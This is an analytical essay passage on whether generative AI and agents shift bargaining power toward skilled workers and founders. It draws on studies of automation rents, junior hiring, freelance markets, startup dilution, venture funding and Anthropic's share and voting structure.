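Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse. Amazon's inventory software first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs. The company now wants robots to take over the physical work, which could leave fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs. Someone who directs AI could likewise gain while the AI does her routine work, then lose when it learns to do the work that few others can do.

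### Why high pay attracts automation

Even if skilled people win higher pay, that gives firms a reason to look for ways to do without them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this effect in US data from 1980 to 2016. They studied industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, so their results don't cover generative AI. They also define rents more narrowly than this account does, as pay above what the same worker could earn in another job, for example because of a union or a licence. Their definition excludes high pay for a scarce skill.

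Suppose a firm pays a worker 100, she could earn 74 elsewhere, and a machine could do her job for 90. The firm automates and saves 10, while she loses 26. If the job had paid 74, the firm would have kept her. Automation of this kind raises profits even though the machine costs more than she could earn elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation had taken over and compared it with the change in the group's wages. When automation took over 10 percentage points more of a group's tasks, wages fell by about 16 percent among its lower-paid members, relative to less affected groups. Wages between the group's 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30 percent on the same measure.

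Overall, the effect was largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which rank people only against others in their own group. A factory worker without a degree could be near the 90th percentile of his group and still earn less than an average lawyer. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks to automation in this period, so the study doesn't show that firms mainly automated the work of highly paid professionals.

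On average, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Losing this extra pay accounts for about a fifth of the relative fall in wages in the groups most exposed to automation. It also offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains, because people moved to less valuable work. In *Study*, an MIT News article (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu said that many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits rose.

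The finding is more a warning than a forecast for people who direct AI. An employer saves as much by replacing someone who is highly paid for a rare skill as by replacing someone who is highly paid because of a union contract. But rare skills have been harder to automate. In the exposed groups, wages at the 99th percentile fell only about as much as those at the bottom, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to well-paid tasks that firms could not yet automate. If AI can do those tasks, the people who do them now could lose their rents too.

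### Where the next experts come from

Firms may also make experienced people scarcer by hiring fewer beginners. In many fields, beginners learn to judge work by doing the simple parts of it. If AI does those parts more cheaply, a firm has less reason to hire beginners, and it may hope to recruit experienced people from other firms later. Autor and Thompson point out that this can't work for every firm, because someone has to give beginners that experience.

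A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 100,000 experienced members, 4,000 of whom retire each year, and beginners need five years to become experienced. If firms cut beginner hiring from 4,000 a year to 2,000, the number of experienced people stays the same for five years, then falls by 2,000 a year, reaching 80,000 fifteen years after the cut. The remaining experienced people could then ask for more pay, but only if demand for their work has not fallen as fast as their numbers.

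Other ways of training beginners could prevent such a shortage. Autor and Thompson expect schools, apprenticeships and other supervised practice to replace some of the training lost with entry-level jobs, much as pilots train in simulators and doctors in residencies. AI can also speed up learning. The call-centre software helped new staff reach a high level sooner, and the imagined assistant for aircraft mechanics could generate realistic faults for trainees to practise on. If beginners needed two years of training instead of five, the number of skilled workers could grow much sooner after pay rose.

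Training takes money and time, so people will train only if they expect the skill to keep its value. A student who thinks AI will do an auditor's job within ten years may choose another career. If she and others do this and AI can't replace auditors, the remaining ones will be able to charge more, but if it can, even a small number of experienced auditors may have no work.

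## What has happened to hiring and pay

If AI has made the people who can direct it harder to replace, employers should be competing for them, and their pay should be rising faster than other workers' pay. To gain relative to capital owners as well, their pay has to rise faster than the value of what they and their AI systems produce. Steady pay for experienced people while firms hire fewer juniors would not be enough to show such a shift, because a firm can need fewer beginners without needing more experts.

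### Higher average pay without a raise

Average pay is a poor test of the claim, because it depends on who works at a firm as well as on what each person earns. Suppose a firm has 10 juniors on $60,000 and 10 seniors on $120,000, so average pay is $90,000. Five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them. Average pay rises 11 percent, to $100,000, though nobody got a raise.

The table shows how revenue is divided if the firm takes in a constant $2.4 million a year, has no other costs, and spends $100,000 on AI agents to do the missing juniors' work.

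| Thousands of dollars a year | Before | Five fewer juniors, no raises | Five fewer juniors, seniors keep pace with owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Seniors | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,333 |
| AI agents | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Left for the firm's owners | 600 | 800 | 667 |
| Average pay per employee | 90 | 100 | 109 |

Without raises, the seniors' income stays the same while the owners' income grows by a third, even though the seniors' share of the wage bill rises from 67 to 80 percent. Each senior would need a real raise of 11 percent to keep pace with the owners.

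Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time, or by comparing what firms offer new hires in similar jobs. Because people usually earn more as they gain experience, a study that follows them also has to compare them with similar people whose jobs AI affects less.

### Fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown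 as fast as in the other three groups. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations. Firms have hired fewer young people into these occupations, but those already in them are no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

One result in this study suggests that AI may be increasing demand for experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand work over to AI from those where they mostly use it for help. Young people's employment fell where AI took over work. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where AI mainly helped, by about 1.5 to 2.4 percent for each standard deviation of such use. Experienced workers' employment also grew faster in occupations that rely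 on tacit knowledge. These differences between occupations are small, and something other than AI could explain them.

The fall in young people's employment could have other causes too. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when the researchers took this into account, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in them has fallen by about 30 points since its mid-2020 peak, but 13 of those points only undid the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, a gap of 13 points opened in the payroll records, but the gap in a national survey was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

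*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations. It used online résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. The May 2026 version found that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023, again mainly because they hired fewer junior workers.

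Senior employment had grown faster at the adopting firms since 2015, and its growth rate did not change after 2022. If AI had made senior people much more valuable, these firms would probably have started paying them more or hiring more of them, but hiring, at least, did not speed up.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, in adopting firms' advertisements, tasks that AI can help with became rarer in junior jobs but not in senior ones. Tasks that used to belong mostly to senior people did not move into junior jobs. There is therefore little sign that firms are using AI to pass expert work to lower-paid staff, which is good news for experienced workers.

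Junior employment started to fall at the beginning of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Few firms could have automated much with it by then, so AI's abilities at the time don't easily explain the fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the fall could be temporary.

Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, also find that advertisements for junior jobs fell more than those for senior jobs in exposed occupations, but they attribute the difference to how easily people could do the jobs from home. The gap opened in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and didn't change when it did. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, however, exposure to AI still predicted less hiring of young people after they allowed for remote work. It is therefore unclear how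 much of the fall AI has caused.

### How share prices reveal exposure to agents

Most of these figures cover a period when people used AI mainly as a chatbot. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues looked specifically at agents in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026). Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). They counted a response as an agent's if it ended with a request to use a tool, for example to run code or search a database. Such responses made up 8.5 percent of tokens in September 2025 and 77 percent a year later.

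Few firms publish how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each firm's exposure from its share price. They compared weekly growth in agent use with the firm's weekly share returns over a 26-week period, after removing the part of those returns explained by the overall stock market. A firm has positive exposure if its shares tend to do better than expected from the market's movement in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, and negative exposure if they tend to do worse.

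The reasoning is that investors know a lot about firms and that share prices reflect that knowledge. If investors think a company will profit from agents, its shares should rise when there are signs that agents are spreading. High exposure on this measure therefore means that shareholders seem to gain when agent use grows, whether or not the firm itself uses agents.

The researchers then counted job postings at 1,784 listed firms before and after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its coding agent. They measured exposure three days before the release, so that share price reactions to it could not affect the measure. Over the next six months, postings grew 4.73 percent less at a firm whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, after the researchers allowed for industry, size and other characteristics. A firm that would otherwise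 have posted 2,000 jobs in that time would have posted about 90 fewer. In the months before the release, exposure had no clear relation to postings.

The effect differed greatly between types of job:

| Type of job advertised | Difference in six-month growth for one standard deviation more exposure | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −4.7% | Yes |
| Senior | −0.5% | No |
| Not senior | −5.1% | Yes |
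| Asks for six or more years of experience | −0.4% | No |
| Asks for zero to five years | −5.2% | Yes |
| Expects the use of AI tools | −1.6% | No |
| Does not mention AI tools | −5.1% | Yes |

Senior jobs clearly held up better than others, but the margin of error for the change in their number runs from a fall of about 3.5 percent to a rise of about 2.5 percent. This doesn't support the idea that firms are rushing to hire experienced people to direct their AI agents.

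Jobs in which employers expect people to use AI tools are the closest match in these data to jobs directing AI. They also held up, but they made up only 2.3 percent of advertisements, or about eight a month at the average firm, so the estimate is imprecise. Their advantage over other jobs is weakly significant if the researchers also allow for each firm's exposure to AI in general, and not significant if they don't. A mention of AI tools also doesn't show how much skill a job takes, since the advertisement could be for an engineer who supervises agents or an assistant who drafts emails with a chatbot.

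### What the exposure measure can miss

Share prices react to many things, so a firm's measured exposure may have little to do with agents. If investors happened to be optimistic about consumer spending in the weeks when agent use grew fastest, retailers would look exposed to agents. Each estimate uses only 26 weeks of data, so a few such coincidences could skew it.

Borri and colleagues checked the measure against what companies later told investors. A firm with exposure one standard deviation higher was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its official filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. This suggests the measure contains some information. But exposure and the date together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in which firms mentioned agents, so the measure is a weak guide to any single firm.

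Postings fell most among healthcare companies, by 6.7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. The fall was small and statistically insignificant in technology and telecommunications, where one would expect agents to have spread furthest. Perhaps technology companies needed more people to build AI products but fewer for other work. Or the exposure measure may reflect something about healthcare companies that is unrelated to agents.

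Three common measures of how far AI can do an occupation's tasks did not reliably predict which firms cut back their job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used one of these measures and found a clear effect only among young workers, whereas Borri and colleagues tested it on firms' postings overall.

A comparison of firms before and after a single date could also mislead if something else hit the same firms in the autumn of 2025, because its effects would be attributed to the release of Claude Code 2.0. The researchers reduce this concern by showing that exposure also predicted slower growth in postings across the whole period they studied, by 2.1 percent over six months. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, since a firm that advertises less may be filling more jobs with its own staff.

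### A company full of agents

Anthropic has given more work to AI agents than most employers have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents working with the company's employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of the company's technical hires, and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

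These are shares, and the company tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, then for every 100 technical staff it started with, the number of juniors rose from 21 to 42. Anthropic may therefore employ more juniors than before, even though it offers them a much smaller share of its new jobs. AI does seem to have played a role. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the report.

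The report supports the idea that skilled attention has become scarce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. But employees have responded by building tools that monitor the agents for them, which lets each person oversee more work and could eventually make skilled attention less scarce.

Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise in a particular field. This fits poorly with the claim that AI shifts economic power to the skilled people who direct it, because knowledge of a field is a large part of what makes good judgement rare.

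None of these figures measures pay. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, so their pay would have to rise a good deal to keep up with the value of their work, though five times as much code isn't worth five times as much money. The researchers argue that workers need a financial stake in successful firms, which suggests they don't expect salaries alone to give workers enough of the gain.

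Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product changes companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) cites researchers who told the Guardian, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, that they questioned the report's framing and Anthropic's motives for publishing it. A fast-growing company that can attract almost any engineer it wants may also prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

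### What experienced people are paid

Advertised pay did not fall at the firms most exposed to agents. Borri and colleagues estimate that it rose 0.6 percent more over six months for each standard deviation of exposure, but this is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate was highest over the first three months, at 1 percent, and even then was only weakly significant.

This is an average across all of a firm's advertisements that state a salary, so it can change with the mix of jobs even if pay for each job stays the same. Senior jobs made up about 11 percent of advertisements in the sample. If they pay twice as much as other jobs, the falls in the table above (0.5 percent for senior jobs and 5.1 percent for others) would raise average advertised pay by about 0.3 percent on the study's measure. The change in mix could account for half of the small rise, and could also hide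 a small fall in pay for the same job.

Borri and colleagues also found that firms increased their capital spending by about 9 percent more for each standard deviation of exposure to AI in general. Exposure to agents made no clear difference to investment after they controlled for general AI exposure. Any savings exposed firms made by hiring fewer people aren't visible in higher advertised pay or in extra investment linked to agents. The savings may have gone to shareholders, to the companies that supply the AI, or to customers through lower prices.

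The payroll records allow a better test, because they show what the same people earned over time. Among workers who stayed at the same firm, both young and old, base pay after inflation has grown more slowly in jobs with more exposure to AI, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Among older people starting a new job, however, pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Employers may be paying a little more to attract experienced people than to keep the ones they have. If so, people whose skills AI makes more valuable would have to change jobs to profit from them. Both differences in pay are small compared with the fall in young people's employment.

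After ChatGPT came out, firms hired fewer young software developers, while base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI made beginners more valuable. If firms cut back mainly on the lowest-paid young developers, average pay for the rest would rise even if no one got a raise.

Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are larger in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most. The payroll study's data are therefore worst at measuring gains for the people most likely to have gained. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $150,000 and receives shares worth $100,000 a year. If her employer doubles the shares to keep her, her total pay rises by 40 percent, but her base pay doesn't change, so the raise wouldn't appear in the study.

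Salaries may need more time to adjust. Employers change them slowly and rarely cut them, so they often respond to lower demand by hiring fewer people. Another possibility, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention based on Autor and Thompson's work, is that AI is raising pay where it takes over simple tasks and lowering it where it takes over expert ones, so the average barely moves. If so, some people who direct AI are already earning more, while others whose skills were equally valuable a few years ago are earning less.

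### Freelancers

Freelancers set their own prices and can take on new clients at any time, so their market should react to AI faster than salaries do. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studies 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 people completed through Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, between January 2021 and March 2026.

Researchers used a statistical model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from their hourly rate and everything in their profile that indicates skill, such as education, work history, portfolio and client reviews. They calculated how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction, and compared kinds of work that AI can do easily with kinds it can't. After the release of ChatGPT, the contribution of the skill information fell by about 7.8 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI,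 relative to work with no exposure. The contribution of the hourly rate rose by about 1.1 percent.

The changes are modest, with clients now giving evidence of skill about 92% of the weight they gave it before. Freelancers with strong profiles also lost some of their advantage in winning contracts, and this advantage shrank most in exposed work. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI makes different people's work more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for the best. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) describes an earlier study in which high-earning freelancers had larger falls in both jobs and pay than others.

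If the claim is right, independent professionals should be among those who gain, so this is evidence against it. But the study probably understates how well experts are doing. Siddiq and Zhang saw profiles and rates only as they stood in March 2026. A designer who stopped using Upwork in 2024 to start a firm with AI agents, but kept her profile online, would count as someone clients no longer wanted. The study also counts contracts instead of earnings, so someone who takes on fewer but larger projects would seem to be doing worse.

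A freelancer's profile also mostly shows how well she can do the work herself, not how well she can direct AI to do it. Nielsen, in *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity*, accepts that AI has made ordinary competence cheap but expects agents to widen the gaps between people again, because some are much better at deciding what to build and picking the best result. This hasn't shown up in the contracts so far. The effects were largest towards the end of the period, and by March 2026 agents already accounted for half of the tokens in OpenRouter's data. But clients on Upwork mostly buy small, separate tasks, and the judgement Nielsen describes may matter more in larger projects.

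### Premiums for AI skills

Reports of high pay for "AI skills" seem to contradict these results. Freelancers who did AI work on Upwork earned over 40 percent more per hour than those who didn't, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). The commercial blog 9am.works cites 34 percent from Upwork's 2026 index. The premium may be shrinking, or Upwork may have counted AI work differently.

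Both figures compare different groups of people. Upwork's research director told Axios that the higher earnings typically went to people who already had experience in their field, such as machine learning experts who added generative AI to their work. Suppose freelancers who use AI earn $70 an hour and others earn $50, a premium of 40 percent. If the first group earned $65 before they took up AI, their pay has risen by less than 8 percent, and someone on $50 who learns the same tools can't expect to earn $70. To measure what the skill itself is worth, a study would have to follow people before and after they learned it and compare them with similar people who didn't.

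Upwork earns money when people hire through its site, so it has a reason to publicise high earnings. But the same index also reports that earnings from the simplest AI work fell by 28 percent in a year, while those from the most complex rose by 45 percent. If the figures are right, people need to be able to handle difficult work as well as use AI to command high pay. That fits the claim that power is shifting to skilled people better than a general premium for AI skills would, but the figures compare freelancers only with each other, not with capital owners.

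## Who owns and controls firms built around AI

Wages are weak evidence of whether skilled people are gaining on capital owners, and ownership is a more direct test. When a founder sells shares to an investor, the deal shows how a skilled person and a capital owner divide a company. Ownership also accounts for gains that wages leave out, such as an engineer's shares or a founder's profit. If AI has strengthened the people who direct it, they should be keeping more of their companies, giving up less control and needing less outside money.

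### What founders keep

A start-up usually sells shares in a series of funding rounds: a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. Each sale shrinks every existing stake by the same proportion. If a sole founder's company sells 20 percent in each round, the founder owns 80 percent after the first round, 64 percent after the second and about 51 percent after the third.

*VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians for software companies that raised money in the first half of 2026, using data from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. The table compares these medians with the stakes founders actually hold. The figures for those stakes come mostly from Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which covers all industries from 2021 to 2025. The Series D figure comes from Carta's *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A*.

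| Round | Median amount raised | Median share sold | Left if founders sold only these shares | Founders' actual median stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | 18% | 82% | 56% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | 18% | 67% | 36% |
| Series B | $25 million | 12% | 59% | 27% (AI), 22% (other) |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | under 10% | about 53% | 16% |
| Series D | $63 million | 8% | about 49% | 11% |

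Founders' actual stakes are much smaller because companies also set shares aside for employees and raise money before and between the main rounds. In a typical case from Walker's *Selling 50 Percent by End of Seed Round Is Not Insane* (2026), founders sell 10 percent before the seed round and 20 percent in it, and reserve about 12 percent for staff, which leaves them 58 percent before Series A.

Start-up founders are keeping more of their companies. Walker reports in *State of Private Markets* that the median share sold in each round from seed to Series C fell from 19 percent to 16 percent in two years. Over three rounds, that change would leave the original owners with 59 percent of a company instead of 53. Founders of AI companies also hold a stake about a quarter larger than other founders do at Series B. But by Series C, founders and employees together hold only about a third of a typical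 start-up, and investors own most of the rest.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in which start-ups get funded. Suppose nine start-ups raise money, and three sell 14 percent of their shares, three sell 18 percent and three sell 22 percent, so the median is 18 percent. If investors then turn away the three that would have sold 22 percent, the median falls to 16 percent, although the other six sell the same share as before.

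Founders seem to be selling smaller stakes in their companies when they raise seed rounds. Early-stage valuations are at record highs even though companies are completing fewer rounds, whereas in earlier booms the two rose together. Walker's *Why Seed Round Dilution Is Falling for Founders* (2026) attributes the change to investors becoming pickier, which gives the start-ups that do raise money more leverage. Founders also expect to go through more rounds before a stock market listing, so they have to sell less in each. These figures exclude founders who fail to raise money.

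The most sought-after founders can now raise the same amount of money by selling a much smaller share of their companies. The 95th-percentile valuation for seed rounds rose from $72 million to $200 million in the year to mid-2026. A founder raising $10 million would have sold about 14 percent of the company at the earlier valuation and 5 percent at the later one. Walker expects that most of these companies will turn out to be worth less than the higher price, in which case their investors have overpaid.

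What a founder receives when the company is sold also depends on the investors' terms, not just on the founder's percentage. Many investors have a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their money back first. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 20 percent of a company that later sells for $20 million. With an ordinary preference, the investor takes $10 million and leaves $10 million for everyone else. If the investor also has a participation right, which adds a share of what remains, the investor takes $12 million and leaves $8 million. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that both kinds of terms were near multi-year lows in early 2026, which is further evidence that founders who can raise money are getting better deals.

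### Smaller teams, but not less money

Start-ups now employ fewer people. Those raising a Series A in 2025 had an average of 14 full-time employees, down from 22 in 2022, according to Walker's *Startup Headcount Is in a Deep Freeze Across All Sectors*. Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (2026) reports a median of four employees at the seed stage and an average of 131 at Series D, down 29 percent from its 2023 peak.

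Founders are raising more money, which is not what we would expect if they needed less capital. Revelio Labs (2025) found that the median Series A grew from $10 million in 2020 to $15 million in 2025, while median headcount fell from 57 to 47. Money raised per employee doubled, from about $160,000 to more than $320,000. Revelio, which analyses workforce data, counts many more people per company than Carta does.

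Start-ups are spending as much as ever or more, because AI bills are replacing payroll, according to Walker's *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small company running agents all day can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on them. But AI suppliers, unlike early employees, do not expect shares. Founders who hire fewer people can therefore keep a larger stake, even if investors' stakes do not shrink, because they keep the shares those employees would have received.

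The employees who do get hired may gain as well. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* puts the median employee share pool at the seed stage at 12 percent, and average team size at 6.2, down from 10.3 in 2021. If a company divided the whole pool equally, each person would get 1.9 percent instead of 1.2. According to Carta, initial share grants to AI engineers grew by 31 percent in about two years, compared with nearly 11 percent for non-managers in general. But start-ups hired 65 percent fewer people in January 2026 than in January 2022, so many fewer people received a grant.

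AI makes it cheaper to start a company. McGrath writes that a founder who once needed $2 million and eighteen months to build a first product can now do it alone in six weeks for the price of a few subscriptions, though she gives no source for these figures. A founder who already has customers can bargain harder with investors, but investors have responded by asking for more. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, estimate from their work at a venture capital firm that the revenue a start-up needs before it can raise money has roughly doubled in five years. Founders now bear more of the early risk themselves, and part of their larger stake compensates them for it.

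In 2025 a former private equity investor predicted that start-ups would soon need only one round of funding before making a profit. *AI-scaled startups are poised to disrupt venture capital* (Beltran, 2025) also quotes investors who disagreed. One recalled that cloud computing had made start-ups cheaper too, and that a boom in venture-funded software companies had followed. Walker argued that if AI makes products easy to build, it also makes them easy to copy, so companies will need money for marketing to stand out. If so, start-ups that use cheap AI labour will still need capital, but at a later stage.

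### Solo founders and famous successes

About 36 percent of the start-ups founded on Carta in 2025 had a single founder, up from 23.7 percent in 2019, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025). The most recent part of the rise is uncertain because Carta's reports give two different figures for 2024, 31 and 35 percent. Investors still mostly fund teams. According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025), solo founders started 35 percent of new companies in 2024 but only 17 percent of those that raised venture capital by the end of that year. Some solo founders without venture capital may not have wanted it, while others may have tried to raise it and failed.

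A count of solo founders also doesn't measure what they earn. Nolan cites government data on 29.8 million American businesses without employees, which had combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, or an average of $57,000 each before expenses. This average shows that working alone is usually not a sign of economic power, though it doesn't show what a full-time founder makes, because many of these businesses are part-time.

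Nolan and McGrath both write about Maor Shlomo, who built Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it, and sold it within months to the website company Wix for $80 million. Shlomo had unusual experience, having previously spent seven years building a company of more than 100 people. AI had replaced engineers and testers for him, but he sold partly because he still needed Wix's skill in consumer marketing to grow further.

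Famous cases like this are a selected sample. Suppose 1,000 people each spend a year on a solo start-up, and one sells the company for $80 million while the rest earn nothing. They average $80,000 each, less than many programmers earn in a job, but newspapers cover only the one who sold. Small teams also sold companies for large sums before generative AI existed. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, or about $77 million per employee.

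Revenue per employee is also misleading because it doesn't measure what employees earn. McGrath mentions Midjourney, an image-generation company that passed $200 million in revenue with about 40 people and no venture funding, or about $5 million per person. If such a company spent $3 million of that on compute and its owners kept $1.5 million, $500,000 would be left for each employee. Midjourney's founder probably gained a great deal because he did not have to share ownership with venture investors, but how much his employees gained can't be inferred from revenue.

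Even experienced founders may be unable to judge everything that AI produces. When J.P. Eggers, a professor at New York University, had business students build start-ups with AI agents, the agents did well on individual tasks, but no student had the specialised knowledge to check all of the agents' work. A solo founder may therefore save on salaries but still need to pay others for expert judgement.

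### Where venture money goes

While small companies try to do without investors, a few very large ones are receiving most of the venture capital. Of the $300 billion that venture investors spent worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, $188 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo, according to Fritjofsson and Sellers. In the United States, PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that the five largest deals totaled $195.6 billion. Excluding them lowers the quarter's total from $267.2 billion to about $72 billion, a drop of 73.2 percent according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026).

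AI companies received 82.7 percent of the money invested in American start-ups in the first nine months of the year, while the number of deals worldwide fell by 23 percent (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*).

The four giant deals have not necessarily taken funding from smaller companies. Fritjofsson and Sellers point out that the remaining $112 billion was in line with recent good quarters. But most of the money goes to companies that build AI, which need enormous amounts of compute. The claim that AI makes founders independent of capital applies to companies that use it, and even a start-up that avoids venture capital may be buying its AI labour from a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars.

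### Shares and votes at Anthropic

People who build AI are not typical of the people who direct it, but their companies show how much the most sought-after skilled people can get from capital owners. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that employees' share options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion at that price, an average of about $44 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

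That average doesn't describe a typical employee, because at least 400 early hires will each have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Employees must also pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, and they owe tax. The stock units, worth about $85 billion, still depended on employees staying at the company when it went public. An engineer who would lose millions of dollars by resigning can threaten to leave less credibly than her wealth suggests, although the shares she already owns may let her live without a job.

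The huge sums also come mainly from the company's growth. If an employee received shares worth $10 each and an investor bought some at the same price, both now hold shares worth $83 each, and neither has gained on the other. To see whether skilled people did better than capital owners, we have to look at their ownership and voting rights. The table combines the share counts with the voting rules in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares.

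| | Approximate stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 9% | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Employees' options and stock units | 13–16% | A special class with votes on limited matters |
| Amazon (before the public offering) | 14–17% | Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares |
| Google (before the public offering) | 14% | Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares |
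| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |

*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's stake at about 240 million shares. The range for employees depends on whether the $1.5 trillion valuation already counts their shares, and it excludes shares they own outright. Amazon doesn't publish its percentage stake in Anthropic, but Nolan (2026) reports estimates that imply the stake was worth $135 billion to $160 billion when Anthropic was worth $965 billion. Nolan puts Google's stake at about $135 billion.

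Anthropic's founders and staff own a normal share of an extraordinarily valuable company, even though their skills are among the rarest in the world. Founders of a typical start-up own about 11 percent after Series D, and the typical employee pool is 16.8 percent after Series C. Before the offering, Amazon and Google together owned about as much of Anthropic as all its founders and employees, or slightly more.

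Anthropic's founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The share pays them nothing, but it prevents investors who own most of the company from outvoting them. The trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Employees had been able to sell some shares before the listing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one such plan in February.

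This is strong evidence that a few founders can raise vast sums from capital owners without giving them control. Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic had raised at $141 billion. The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker, because the founders of Google and Facebook also held shares with extra votes when their companies went public, in 2004 and 2012, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg kept a majority of the votes. Large technology companies may also prefer non-voting shares because controlling a competitor could cause trouble with antitrust regulators.

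### Bidding for researchers

Competition between capital owners has raised pay for leading AI researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people got offers of that size, and that these were not simply signing bonuses.

Some companies have paid billions to hire a start-up's key people without buying the start-up. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hire its founders. In July 2025 it paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive and a small group of researchers. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed behind, and another start-up bought the rest of the company within days. The few people Google wanted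 had a lot of bargaining power, but their colleagues had no part in the deal their jobs now depended on.

Researchers can also leave and raise money on their reputation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 for Safe Superintelligence, which had about ten employees and no product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, investors got about 17 percent of the company, which is close to the median for an ordinary software seed round, but they paid almost 500 times as much.

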